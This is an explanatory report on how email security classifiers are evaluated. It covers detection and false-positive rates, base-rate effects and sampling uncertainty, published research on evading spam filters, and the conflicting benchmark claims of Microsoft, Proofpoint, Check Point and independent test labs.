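# Robustness benchmarks for security classifiers: measuring degradation under attack and what email security vendors should publish

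## What does a security classifier do, and what does its detection rate mean?

A security classifier is a model trained to label items such as emails, web addresses or files as malicious or benign. Most people encounter these models in email, where large mailbox providers run them on incoming messages. Other companies sell additional filters to organisations that want more protection. Vendors advertise these products with a detection rate, the share of malicious items that the product flags, and the advertised rate is often above 99%.

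A detection rate measured on live mail describes only the mail that arrived during the test. Attackers can see which of their messages fail and rewrite them. A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how much detection a classifier loses when someone alters malicious items to get past it. Researchers have developed such benchmarks further for malware than for email.

### The path of one email

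Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and sends an accounts clerk an email with an invoice attached and a link to a fake login page. The clerk's company uses Microsoft 365 for email and pays for the Defender for Office 365 filter, which Microsoft documents as working in four phases.

In the first phase, the service examines the connection by checking the reputation of the sending server's IP address and of the sending domain. It refuses mail from known bad ones. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* says this step rejects most spam, while the Defender documentation says attackers now overcome such blocks fairly easily. Both can be true because the step stops an enormous volume of crude bulk mail but lets through a fraudster using a server with a good reputation.

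Defender next authenticates the sender, mainly through three standards. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail on its behalf. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to the message. DMARC checks that the SPF and DKIM results match the domain the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner require them. These standards don't establish that the sender is honest, because a fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's can pass all three checks. Defender therefore also learns whom each user normally writes to and looks for senders who merely resemble a usual contact.

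The service examines the message's content only in the third phase. An antivirus engine scans the attachment for known malware. Some machine-learning models score the header, body text and links, while others analyze the message's structure and word frequencies. The service also opens the attachment, and any links that earlier checks found suspicious, in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can observe what they do.

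The email system then uses the scores to decide what to do with each message. Microsoft gives each message a spam confidence level, where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam. The action depends partly on the customer's policy. According to Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*, high-confidence spam goes to the junk folder under the default policy and to quarantine under the stricter presets. Messages the filter labels as high-confidence phishing always go to quarantine.

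The process continues after delivery. If new information later shows that the message is malicious, a feature called zero-hour auto purge can remove it from the inbox, though Microsoft limits the search to the last 48 hours of delivered mail. Defender also rewrites links so that it can check them again when the clerk clicks them.

So "detected" may mean that the clerk never saw the message, that it sat in a junk folder where the clerk could still open it, or that it was removed the next day, perhaps after the clerk had typed in a password. A product's detection rate depends on which of these its maker counts. The rate also normally measures the whole sequence, not any single model in it.

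### Gateways and integrated products

A company can add a second vendor's filter in one of two places. A secure email gateway (SEG) receives all incoming mail before the mailbox provider does. To set this up, the company changes its MX record, the public directory entry that specifies where other mail servers should deliver its mail. An integrated cloud email security (ICES) product connects to the mailboxes through the provider's programming interface, without changing the MX record. Microsoft says that, on its service, ICES products run after Defender and move messages out of the inbox or another folder. Cloudflare (2021) traces the term ICES to a market guide that the research firm Gartner published that year.

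The position determines what mail the product sees. A gateway gets everything, including the mass of crude spam that any competent filter stops. An ICES product mostly gets what the provider has failed to stop, which is a smaller and harder set. The testing organisation Virus Bulletin handles this with a separate measure. In the methodology of Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* tests, the incremental detection rate is

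$$\text{IDR} = \frac{\text{malicious messages the add-on detects}}{\text{malicious messages Microsoft 365 did not filter}}.$$

If the provider stops 990 of 1,000 malicious messages and the add-on catches 5 of the remaining 10, the add-on's incremental rate is 50% and the combined rate is 99.5%. A vendor could advertise either rate, though the add-on caught the same five messages in both cases.

A gateway that modifies messages before they reach a second filter can also disrupt the authentication signals that the second filter relies on. Microsoft recommends an additional standard, ARC, which carries the original authentication results along with the message.

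### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

Every decision about a message has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a malicious message that the filter flags, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious message that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a legitimate message that the filter flags, and a true negative (TN) is a legitimate message that it lets through. Three rates follow:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

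The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious mail that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged mail that is malicious, so it gives the chance that a message in quarantine belongs there.

Take 1,000,000 messages of which 1% are malicious, and a filter with a detection rate of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

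| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |

The filter misses 10 malicious messages and wrongly blocks 990 legitimate ones. Both error rates are one in a thousand, but the filter makes 99 times as many errors on legitimate mail because there is 99 times as much of it. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that are malicious, is 9,990 out of 10,980, or about 91%.

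Precision falls further as attacks get rarer. Writing $p$ for the share of messages that are malicious, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate, *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

With the same filter, precision is 50% when one message in a thousand is malicious and about 9% when one in ten thousand is. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not show this drop. In the earlier example, where one message in a hundred is malicious, a filter that let everything through would be 99% accurate.

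Ignoring the rarity of attacks when reading such figures is known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100. At that rate, the filter in the example would block 9,900 legitimate messages, nearly as many as the malicious ones it caught. Email filters need a far lower rate, and Microsoft's service agreement promises a false-positive ratio below 1 in 250,000.

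A vendor can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the filter flags a message. A lower threshold catches more malicious mail but also blocks more legitimate mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. When a false positive was weighted 10 times as heavily as a missed spam message, the classifier missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When it was weighted 1,000 times as heavily, the classifier missed 165 and blocked 1, so detection fell from 80% to 66% in exchange for blocking one fewer legitimate message.

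A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. It also depends on whether the tester chose that threshold before or after seeing the test data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns that calibrating the threshold on the test data makes results too optimistic, since nobody can tune a deployed filter on mail that hasn't arrived yet.

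### Pooled rates and small samples

Some kinds of malicious email are far more common than others. Suppose a test contains 400,000 bulk spam messages and 100 targeted messages, and the filter misses 40 of each. It detects 99.99% of the bulk spam but only 60% of the targeted messages. Overall, it misses 80 of 400,100 messages, a detection rate of about 99.98%.

The pooled rate is an average weighted by volume, and the targeted messages carry a weight of only 0.025%. The pooled rate would have been 99.990% if the filter had caught all 100 of them and 99.965% if it had caught none, a difference of 0.025 percentage points. A high pooled rate can therefore hide a failure to detect targeted fraud such as business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a trusted person or company and often sends no link or attachment.

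Reporting the kinds separately solves that problem and exposes another one, which is that 100 messages is not many. A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample. For a detection rate *D* measured on $n$ malicious messages, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{D(1-D)}{n}}.$$

If testers drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval for the targeted messages runs from about 50% to 70%, so the test could hardly distinguish this filter from a rival that scored 65%. The interval for the pooled rate extends only about 0.004 percentage points either side of the estimate, but that rate mostly reflects how the filter handles bulk spam.

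The formula is unreliable near 100%, where it can give an interval of zero width. In that range, it is easier to use the rule that a filter with no misses in $n$ trials may still have a true miss rate of up to about $3/n$. For example, a filter that catches all 100 test messages could still miss about 3% of such messages in general. The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent, but a hundred copies from one campaign are closer to a single observation. No interval corrects for a sample that doesn't represent the mail the filter will receive.

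### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion means changing a malicious item so that a deployed classifier labels it benign. Spam filters were among the first classifiers researchers attacked this way. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, to the spam experiments of 2004, a decade before the better-known work on fooling image recognition.

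To evade word-based filters, spammers misspelled incriminating words and padded their messages with innocent ones. Around 2005 they began putting the text inside an image, where those filters could not find it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat the extraction.

In the 2004 experiment, Dalvi and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the filter and allowed up to 20 added words per message. The naive Bayes classifier missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Its false positives stayed at 2, so someone watching only for complaints about blocked mail would have noticed no change. When the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, the classifier missed 408.

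The same paper also tested a second classifier that anticipated the added words. It missed 93, about as many as the original had missed with no attack, but it was given the attacker's costs and strategy, which a real defender has to guess. The collapse to zero is also limited evidence because it happened to a word-counting model used alone. Adding words to an email would not affect a check of the sending server's reputation.

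Real spammers do not usually have a copy of the filter either. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and assumes instead that any spammer can open an account behind the filter, send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek simulated this attack against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. To disguise one spam, an attacker working from a list of 1,000 common English words needed a median of 34 word changes and about 25,000 test messages against a naive Bayes filter, and a median of 12 changes and about 10,000 messages against a maximum-entropy filter. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack never got started, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek had designed their algorithm for easy analysis and expected that an experienced spammer would need far fewer test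 messages.

Researchers now sort attackers by what they know about the classifier. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the classifier's training data, the features it measures, its learning algorithm, and its trained parameters.

- An attacker with perfect knowledge, also called a white-box attacker, has all four. Hardly any criminal is in this position. Testers use it to estimate the worst case.
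- A limited-knowledge or gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, craft messages that defeat the substitute, and send them to the real target in the hope that they work there too.
- A zero-knowledge or black-box attacker can only submit items and observe the results.

Biggio and Roli point out that "zero" is an exaggeration, because anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it is a spam filter and can guess what sort of change might matter. Limiting attackers to black-box access also gives the defender little protection, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

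Many attackers do not use algorithms. NIST cites a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 evasive pages, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images.

### Accuracy and robustness

An ordinary test set is a collection of past messages with known labels. A good score shows that the classifier can sort mail resembling that collection, though even then the score can be misleading. Arp and colleagues trained a known Android malware detector on benign apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it detected 96% of the malware. When they took the malicious apps from Google's store as well, detection fell to 85% without any attack, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The model had partly learned to recognize where an app came from.

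Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep detecting malicious mail when somebody is trying to evade it. It differs from resistance to drift, the gradual change in mail over time that makes any trained filter less accurate. Drift would happen even without the filter, whereas evasion is a response to it. Dalvi and colleagues observed that methods for adapting a model to changing data do not account for changes that depend on the model itself.

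A buyer also cannot infer robustness from accuracy. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on unaltered data loses that advantage as attacks get stronger. NIST calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, partly because training a model on altered examples, one of the more promising defences, tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. A vendor that competes on its published detection rate therefore has some reason to avoid that defence.

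Academic practice has not been much better than marketing here. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences that applied machine learning to security problems. They found that more than half gave an at least partly inadequate account of what an attacker might do to the model.

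## Why do email security vendors' detection rates contradict one another?

In July 2025 Microsoft reported that its Defender filter had a miss rate of 0.003% for malicious email, according to Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender*. *Seeing the Full Picture*, a 2026 post by Proofpoint, which sells a competing gateway, reports that for the median customer, 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. Proofpoint's figure is about 9,000 times Microsoft's, but both could be correct because the companies were counting different things in different mail.

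### Microsoft's quarterly benchmark

Microsoft published its first comparison of Defender with other companies' filters on 17 July 2025, according to BornCity's *Comparison of Microsoft Defender for Office 365 and third-party ICES software*. The data are telemetry that Microsoft's systems record while protecting real customers. Because Microsoft runs the mailboxes, it can see what reaches them whichever extra filter a customer has bought. It compared customers who use Defender alone with those who have a gateway in front of it and those who have an ICES product behind it.

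For the gateways, Microsoft counted the threats that each of seven products had missed and divided by the number of people protected, to get misses per 1,000 users. Defender had the fewest. Microsoft has since changed what it counts as a miss:

- In July 2025, a gateway missed a threat if it neither stopped the message before delivery nor removed it shortly afterwards. Microsoft held Defender to a stricter rule, under which a threat that reached the mailbox was a miss even if Defender removed it later.
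- In December 2025, in Microsoft's *Clarity in complexity*, the more lenient rule appeared with no separate one for Defender.
- In March 2026, in Microsoft's *From transparency to action*, any threat that a product failed to detect before delivery became a miss, and the comparison covered only high-severity threats.

The fourth report, in June 2026, kept the March rule. In it, Microsoft wrote that the next-closest gateway had "2.5 times more misses" than Defender, and also that Defender missed 59% fewer threats than that gateway. These are the same result, because if Defender misses 41 threats for every 100 that the gateway misses, the gateway misses about two and a half times as many. Microsoft says the gap has stayed consistent across all four reports, which is a little surprising, since the rule for gateways became stricter and the class of threats became narrower over that time. The ratio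 also doesn't show how many threats got through, since it would be the same if the two products had missed 2 and 5 threats per 1,000 users, or 200 and 500.

For ICES products, Microsoft instead counts a catch whenever the product moves a message to another folder through the Graph API, the programming interface to the mailboxes. If Defender had already flagged the message, the catch is a duplicate. Microsoft expresses the product's contribution as a percentage of Defender's total catch, so a gain of 0.13% means about 13 extra malicious messages for every 10,000 that Defender caught. The averages across vendors were as follows:

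| Report | Gain in malicious mail caught | Gain in spam caught | Gain in promotional mail caught | Defender's share of malicious mail removed after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.30% | 0.51% | 20% | not reported |
| December 2025 | 0.5% | 1.65% | 9.4% | 45% |
| March 2026 | 0.24% | 0.29% | 13.7% | 70.8% |
| June 2026 | 0.13% | 0.28% | 16.85% | 96.03% |

Microsoft averages the four gains in malicious catch to 0.29%, calls them "relatively nominal", and credits its own improvements for the decline over the last three quarters. The July 2025 figure isn't comparable with the others because Microsoft changed its method in December, after talking to the vendors. It corrected for products that take a copy of each message or send it back through Microsoft's servers, since these products could make it look as though both filters had detected the same threat. It also began counting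 the messages that zero-hour auto purge, Defender's clean-up feature, removed after the add-on had let them through. The spam gain also fell from 1.65% to 0.29% in a single quarter, which is abrupt for a change in product quality. A change in the mix of customers or vendors could have contributed.

The last column of the table is easy to misread. Defender's share was 45% and the add-ons' share was 55% in December 2025, and the shares were 70.8% and 29.2% in March 2026. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the denominator must be the malicious messages that one of the two products removed. Neither share includes messages that stayed in the inbox because nobody recognised them. In the trade press, Datta's *Microsoft Defender removes 70 per cent of malicious emails* put the March figure in its headline, where it sounds like a poor overall detection rate. The security company OPSWAT used the same figure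 as evidence of gaps in email defences, in Mitchell's *8.3 Billion Phishing Threats in 90 Days*.

A rising share doesn't show that less malicious mail is reaching people, either. If the add-ons' gain $g$ and Defender's share $s$ refer to the same set of messages, then Defender's own removals after delivery, as a percentage of everything it caught, come to

$$g \times \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

That gives about 0.4% for the December 2025 report, 0.6% for March 2026 and 3% for June 2026. The calculation is rough because both inputs are averages over vendors, but it suggests that Defender was removing several times as much mail after delivery in the June report as in the earlier reports. Either Defender had become better at finding malicious mail it had already delivered, or it was delivering more of it.

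Before publishing its first report, Microsoft asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to review its method. In SE Labs' *Why Independent Testing Matters More Than Ever in Email Security*, its founder Simon Edwards argued that buyers should have both live data and tests that use crafted messages. He said live data show how products cope with the full range of everyday threats, while crafted messages let a tester aim advanced or novel techniques at particular features of a product. SE Labs sells tests that use crafted messages, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the reasoning is sound. SE Labs describes reviewing Microsoft's approach, not auditing its counts. SE Labs also praised Microsoft for proposing clear definitions of catches and misses, but Microsoft had changed its definition of a miss by the following March.

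Rob Lefferts, the Microsoft vice president in charge of threat protection, published a further update in the series, *Latest Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking insights*, on 17 September 2026.

### The rivals' replies

Check Point objected that Microsoft had left out the malicious messages its product quarantined before delivery. The product connects to Microsoft 365 as an ICES product does, but it stops messages before they arrive, as a gateway does. Microsoft classed it as ICES and counted the messages it moved. In *Prevention Before the Inbox* (June 2026), Check Point points out that a filter can only move a message that has already arrived. The company says Microsoft evidently never looked in the Check Point quarantine, and it calls the "lack of attention to detail for the second year in a row" disappointing.

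Microsoft's definition of a catch supports Check Point's position, so a low score on this measure is not evidence that its product stops little. Check Point instead cites Gartner's ratings, which are less convincing because they are analysts' assessments, not measured detection rates. Gartner gave Check Point 3.49 for core email protection, the highest of 14 vendors, and gave Microsoft 3.15. A count of the messages Check Point quarantined would be better evidence, but it would need to include Defender's verdict on each one, since Defender might have caught many of them too.

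In its reply, Proofpoint says that nobody should believe a vendor's report about its competitors, though the data are still useful. Its main objection is that a gateway stops mail before Microsoft sees it, so a measurement inside Microsoft's systems covers only the mail that the gateway let through. It also objects to counting removal after delivery as a success, because the malicious message sat in someone's inbox until it was removed.

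Proofpoint's own figures come from trials in which it compared its verdicts with those of a company's existing filter on the same live mail. It pooled 696 of these assessments, from July 2025 to April 2026, to get the median of 27.1%. It also counted 408 "advanced threats" a year reaching the inbox per 1,000 users behind Microsoft. Of these, 70.5% were phishing, 22.3% malware, 5.4% business email compromise and 1.8% messages that try to get the victim to make a phone call. Proofpoint published comparable counts for other vendors:

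| Existing filter | Advanced threats missed per 1,000 users in a year |
|---|---|
| Google | 505 |
| Barracuda | 494 |
| Mimecast | 455 |
| Microsoft | 408 |
| Trend Micro | 320 |
| Cisco | 238 |

The table has no row for Proofpoint, and this method couldn't produce a meaningful one. It counts a threat only when Proofpoint detects it, so Proofpoint would score zero. Proofpoint's analysis also covers threats that the existing filter caught and Proofpoint missed, but the post gives no figure for them.

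Proofpoint claims that it detects 99.999% of threats, with about one missed threat in every 5 million messages and fewer than one false positive in every 30 million. The first two figures are consistent if about 2% of all messages are malicious, because 5 million messages would then contain 100,000 threats, and missing one of them gives a detection rate of 99.999%. But this consistency doesn't show how many threats Proofpoint missed without anybody noticing.

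Trend Micro's response to the first report was gentler. It called Microsoft's method "a step forward" and listed features that the method doesn't cover, such as analysis of an email's writing style to spot impersonation and the removal of hidden threats from attachments. Listing omitted features is a weak objection to a benchmark of outcomes. If analysing writing style catches more fraud, the product's count of misses should fall, whether or not Microsoft mentions the feature. Trend Micro gave no rival count of misses.

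Vendors tend to argue for the kind of product they sell. Gateway makers stress what happens before delivery. Abnormal AI, which sells an ICES product, sides with Microsoft against the gateways. Its *Microsoft + Abnormal* (2026) argues that every gateway has the same weakness against well-written fraud with no link or attachment. The vendors also have money at stake. On 1 July 2026, Microsoft added a version of Defender to a subscription that many large companies already had, which gave them a reason to drop a gateway. Yet the rivals are also business partners, and Microsoft has integrated Proofpoint's add-on into the Defender console for customers who run both.

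Vendors were publishing figures on one another's failures well before this benchmark. In 2022 KnowBe4, a security-training company, relayed Check Point's finding, from an analysis of nearly three million emails, that Defender missed 18.8% of phishing messages, up from 10.8% in 2020. Defender missed 2% of business email compromise, 21% of messages designed to steal passwords, and 42% of financial phishing that, according to Check Point, attackers had crafted specifically to get past it. Check Point had bought Avanan, a maker of add-on filters for Microsoft 365, in 2021. KnowBe4 later became one of Microsoft's ICES partners.

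### How two vendors can both be right

Suppose 1,000 malicious messages arrive at a company and two filters, A and B, each catch 800 of them. Suppose also that the filters fail independently, so a message that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| A misses | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

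The makers of A and B can each truthfully announce that the other's product missed 20% of the threats their own caught, 160 out of 800. Neither has any record of the 40 messages that got past both. Even if they pooled their data, they would know of only 960 threats, and each product would appear to have caught 83% when the true rate is 80%.

If filters A and B make errors independently, the share of A's catches that get past B equals B's miss rate, however good or bad A is. If A had caught only 10 of the 1,000 messages, about 2 of those 10 would still have got past B, and A's maker could still have advertised the 20%. Proofpoint's 27.1% is the same type of statistic, so although it may be informative about Defender, it isn't evidence that Proofpoint's filter is better.

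Pooled data would allow an estimate of the number of threats nobody saw. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch and mark some, return them, catch a second batch, and see how many carry marks. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the two filters' catches and $n_{AB}$ is the number that both caught, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{800 \times 800}{640} = 1{,}000.$$

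The estimate works only if the filters' failures are independent, and they probably aren't. Crude spam is easy for every filter to catch, while a plain, well-written request from a plausible address is hard for most of them. If the filters still catch 800 messages each but tend to miss the same ones, so that 150 get past both, they must have 750 catches in common and only 50 each that the other missed. Each maker could then claim that just 6% of its catches got past the other filter, and the formula would give a total of 853 messages instead of 1,000. The filters would seem to agree more closely, even though together they missed almost four times as many messages as they would if their failures were independent.

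### Where the disagreement comes from

Each vendor in this dispute relies on its own judgement of which messages were malicious, so it counts its own false alarms as misses by any rival that let those messages through. If filter A in the example also wrongly flagged 200 legitimate messages that B correctly let through, A's maker would record 1,000 catches, of which 360 had got past B. The apparent bypass rate would rise from 20% to 36%.

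Microsoft's comparison with gateways has a subtler version of this problem. Defender scans whatever a customer's gateway lets through, so it exposes the gateway's misses immediately. If the customer has only Defender, no second filter scans the mail, and Defender's misses are found only if Microsoft later revises its verdict or somebody reports the message. The comparison therefore probably undercounts Defender's misses relative to the gateways'. The ICES comparison may also favour Defender, because one of Microsoft's categories holds "non-malicious" messages that an add-on moved, which Microsoft describes as possible false positives. If Microsoft's own systems assign the categories, a skilful fraud that Defender still fails to recognise would be put in that category, and the add-on would get no credit for catching it.

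Much of the gap between 0.003% and 27.1% comes from different denominators. Proofpoint says it matches unique threat identifiers, whereas a miss rate for malicious emails is probably based on a count of messages. For example, a week might bring ten threats: seven mass campaigns of 10,000 identical messages each, and three single messages to chosen victims. A filter that stopped all the campaigns and let through the three single messages would miss 30% of the threats but only 0.004% of the messages.

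The add-ons' small gains also depend on the choice of denominator. Suppose Defender catches 99,800 of 100,000 malicious messages, and an add-on catches 130 of the remaining 200. Microsoft's method divides the 130 by 99,800, so the add-on contributes 0.13%. Virus Bulletin's independent tests use the incremental detection rate, which is the share of missed messages that the add-on catches. Here that rate is 65%, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. Microsoft's results could therefore be accurate even if the add-ons' contribution is more than "nominal". They could equally come from an add-on that caught 5% of a much larger number of misses, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

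Misses per 1,000 users can be calculated without knowing how many threats arrived, but the comparison is fair only if users of different products face the same number of attacks. If one company receives 10,000 malicious messages per 1,000 users and another receives 2,000, a filter with a 99% detection rate will miss 100 per 1,000 users at the first company and 20 at the second. Customers do differ. In Check Point's 2022 analysis, Defender's miss rate for phishing was between 50% and 70% in larger organisations, against 18.8% overall. Companies that pay for a gateway may be larger than those that don't, or attacked more often, which would inflate the gateways' misses in Microsoft's benchmark. Proofpoint's sample has a different bias, because a company that agrees to try a new filter may well have been unhappy with its old one.

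Proofpoint is right that Microsoft sees only the messages gateways let through. Microsoft can still count what a gateway missed, but nobody can calculate the gateway's detection rate from that count without knowing what it blocked. Some messages may not be counted by anyone. Proofpoint describes attackers abusing Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature that lets office printers and old software send unauthenticated mail to colleagues, and says it saw such messages arrive without any filter scoring or logging them.

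Vendors also disagree about whether a threat counts as missed if the filter removes it after delivery. Proofpoint's headline figures include a median of 41.7 minutes "for Microsoft to detect threats Proofpoint had already blocked". If that is right, Microsoft did eventually detect at least some of the threats that got past it. Elsewhere in the same post, Proofpoint describes the 41.7 minutes as the time a threat spent in Microsoft's system before Proofpoint condemned it, and argues that auto purge would not have removed these threats. The figure doesn't support that argument, since auto purge can remove mail up to 48 hours after delivery. It does support Proofpoint's more basic point that users are exposed in the meantime, because 42 minutes is plenty of time to click on a link. A rate that counts only threats stopped before delivery measures how often users are exposed, while one that also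 credits later removal measures how much malicious mail remains. A buyer could reasonably want either, but a vendor can make the same filter look better or worse by switching between them.

The vendors' figures cover different periods. The gateway data in Microsoft's December 2025 report covered June to August 2025, and the next set covered November 2025 to January 2026, so September and October are missing from what Microsoft calls four consecutive quarters. Proofpoint's table covers a full year. Its 408 misses per 1,000 users average about 102 per quarter, so comparing the annual figure directly with one of Microsoft's quarterly counts would overstate the misses fourfold.

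Vendors also classify threats differently. Microsoft now reports on "high-severity" threats and Proofpoint on "advanced" ones, and these classes may not contain the same messages. Moving the boundary of a class can change a result greatly. In Check Point's 2022 analysis, Defender missed 2% of business email compromise and 42% of specially crafted financial phishing, a class that included fake invoices. A fake invoice from an impersonated supplier could plausibly belong to either class. The rarest classes may also matter most to the victim. Business email compromise made up only 5.4% of the threats that Proofpoint found after Microsoft's filtering, or about 22 a year per 1,000 users, but a single one can cost a company more than thousands of spam messages.

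### Attackers who respond to the filter

None of these figures measures how a filter performs against an attacker who adapts to it, though some of the mail behind them was evasive. Check Point said Defender's phishing misses rose from 10.8% to 18.8% between 2020 and 2022 because attackers were designing more messages to beat Microsoft, not because Defender had become worse. That may be true, but the rise can't establish it, because a different set of customers or a broader definition of phishing could produce the same increase.

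The 42% miss rate for crafted financial phishing comes closest to a measure of robustness, but it lacks a baseline because Check Point did not report how Defender handled the same messages before the attackers altered them. The rate also doesn't show how many attempts the attackers made, or what would have happened if those who failed had tried again.

Testing on live mail favors less popular filters. Most attackers need to get past Microsoft's filter, so they have the most reason to test their messages against it. A filter with few customers may miss little partly because hardly any attackers have tried to get past it, and it could lose that advantage if many companies switched to it.

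## What do independent email security tests measure?

An independent laboratory avoids one difficulty in the vendors' dispute because it sends the malicious messages itself, so it knows how many there were and can count those that every filter missed. It can also give each product the same mail on the same days. But the results depend on what mail the lab sends, and labs get their mail in very different ways.

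Virus Bulletin relays real messages from live feeds and writes none of its own. It runs VBSpam, a quarterly test of complete email filters, as well as the add-on test that uses the incremental detection rate. SE Labs used to combine targeted attacks that it built itself with public attacks collected from the internet while they were under way. It dropped the public attacks in May 2025, according to the change log in its *Advanced Security Email Testing Methodology 2.3* (2025). *Email Phishing & BEC Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) describes a test that another lab, Artifact Security, planned for spring 2026, made up only of crafted phishing and business email compromise (BEC).

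| | Virus Bulletin, add-on test | SE Labs | Artifact Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Live feeds of real spam, phishing and malware | Built in the lab, modelled on known attacks | Built in the lab from public threat intelligence |
| Product setup | Usually done with the vendor; generally available versions only | Vendor's recommended settings; 10 days of clean mail beforehand on request | A baselining period of about two weeks |
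| Scoring | Share of missed mail that the add-on catches, plus false positives | −10 to +10 points per message, depending on where it ends up | In a separate methodology document |
| Funding | Vendors can join on commercial terms; the lab may add other products | Partner services, including detailed data and use of award logos | Self-funded; sells use of the report, awards and troubleshooting |
| Feedback to vendors | Weekly, with the missed messages, but none during official test periods | Basic data free, detailed data for partners | Scores, scenarios and product logs |
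| Opting out | Private testing; no withdrawal once an official period starts | Vendors have been able to stay anonymous | Allowed for technical limitations |
| Disputes | Within 10 business days; the lab decides | Vendors can contest mistakes | Two weeks before publication |

### Real mail from live feeds

For the VBSpam report of June 2026, Virus Bulletin relayed 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate messages and 53 newsletters to eleven products over 16 days. Nearly four fifths of the spam came from one source, Project Honey Pot. About 11,000 of the spam messages linked to a phishing or malware site, and about 3,500 had a malicious attachment. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026*, combine both kinds of error in one score:

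$$\text{final score} = \text{spam catch rate} - 5 \times \text{weighted false-positive rate}.$$

The weighting counts a newsletter as a fifth of an ordinary message. Virus Bulletin certifies products that score at least 98 and deliver mail quickly enough. The nine certified products scored between 99.2 and 99.99. The open-source filter Rspamd scored 51.6 because it caught only 68.0% of the spam and wrongly flagged 39 legitimate messages.

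Within that range the ranking means little. NoSpamProxy came first after missing about 12 spam messages out of nearly 98,000, and SEPPmail's filter missed about 17. One more small campaign could have reversed their order. None of the nine flagged any of the 1,177 legitimate messages, but by the $3/n$ rule their actual false-positive rates could be as high as 1 in 390, far above the 1 in 250,000 that Microsoft promises. A test of this size can't confirm the error rates that good filters advertise, though it can identify a poor filter.

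The September results were similar. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) covers ten full products and one open-source product. Nine of the ten full products earned certification, and six of those nine earned the higher VBSpam+ award, which requires catching at least 99.5% of spam with no false positives on ordinary legitimate mail. Bitdefender's product, for example, caught 99.994% of the spam and 99.970% of the phishing.

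These were half of the products that Virus Bulletin tested. The vendors of the other half chose private testing, and Virus Bulletin doesn't publish those products' results or names. A vendor with a weak product has an obvious reason to test it privately, but a vendor might also do so to try out an unreleased version. The result of nine passes out of ten therefore applies only to products whose vendors agreed to publication, not to email filters in general.

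### What relaying changes

Virus Bulletin can't deliver a captured message exactly as the criminal sent it. Its rules for the add-on test, which draws on the same mail as VBSpam, describe several changes. The message comes from the lab's IP address, the sending server identifies itself by a different name, and the recipient becomes a test account. The lab records the original details in a header. In VBSpam, the testers also set up every product to read the original sender's address, either from the headers or through a special mail command. This gives reputation checks most of the information they need, though a customer's filter wouldn't normally work that way.

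The lab also replaces any mention of the original recipient inside the message, which can break the sender's DKIM signature. The attacker behind one of the June phishing messages sent it through Jira, a widely used service-desk product made by Atlassian, so it had a valid Atlassian signature. Răileanu and Luca give that signature as one reason the message was hard to block. If relaying broke the signature, the message was easier to block in the test than in the real attack. For a filter that recognises criminals by the domains they sign with, a broken signature could instead make the test harder.

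A larger limitation is that many of the messages in the feeds come from spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses. Anything sent to a trap is almost certainly unwanted, so the lab can label it with confidence. But traps mostly attract senders who gather addresses in bulk. A fraudster posing as a supplier targets the accounts clerk who pays invoices, and has no reason to write to an address nobody uses.

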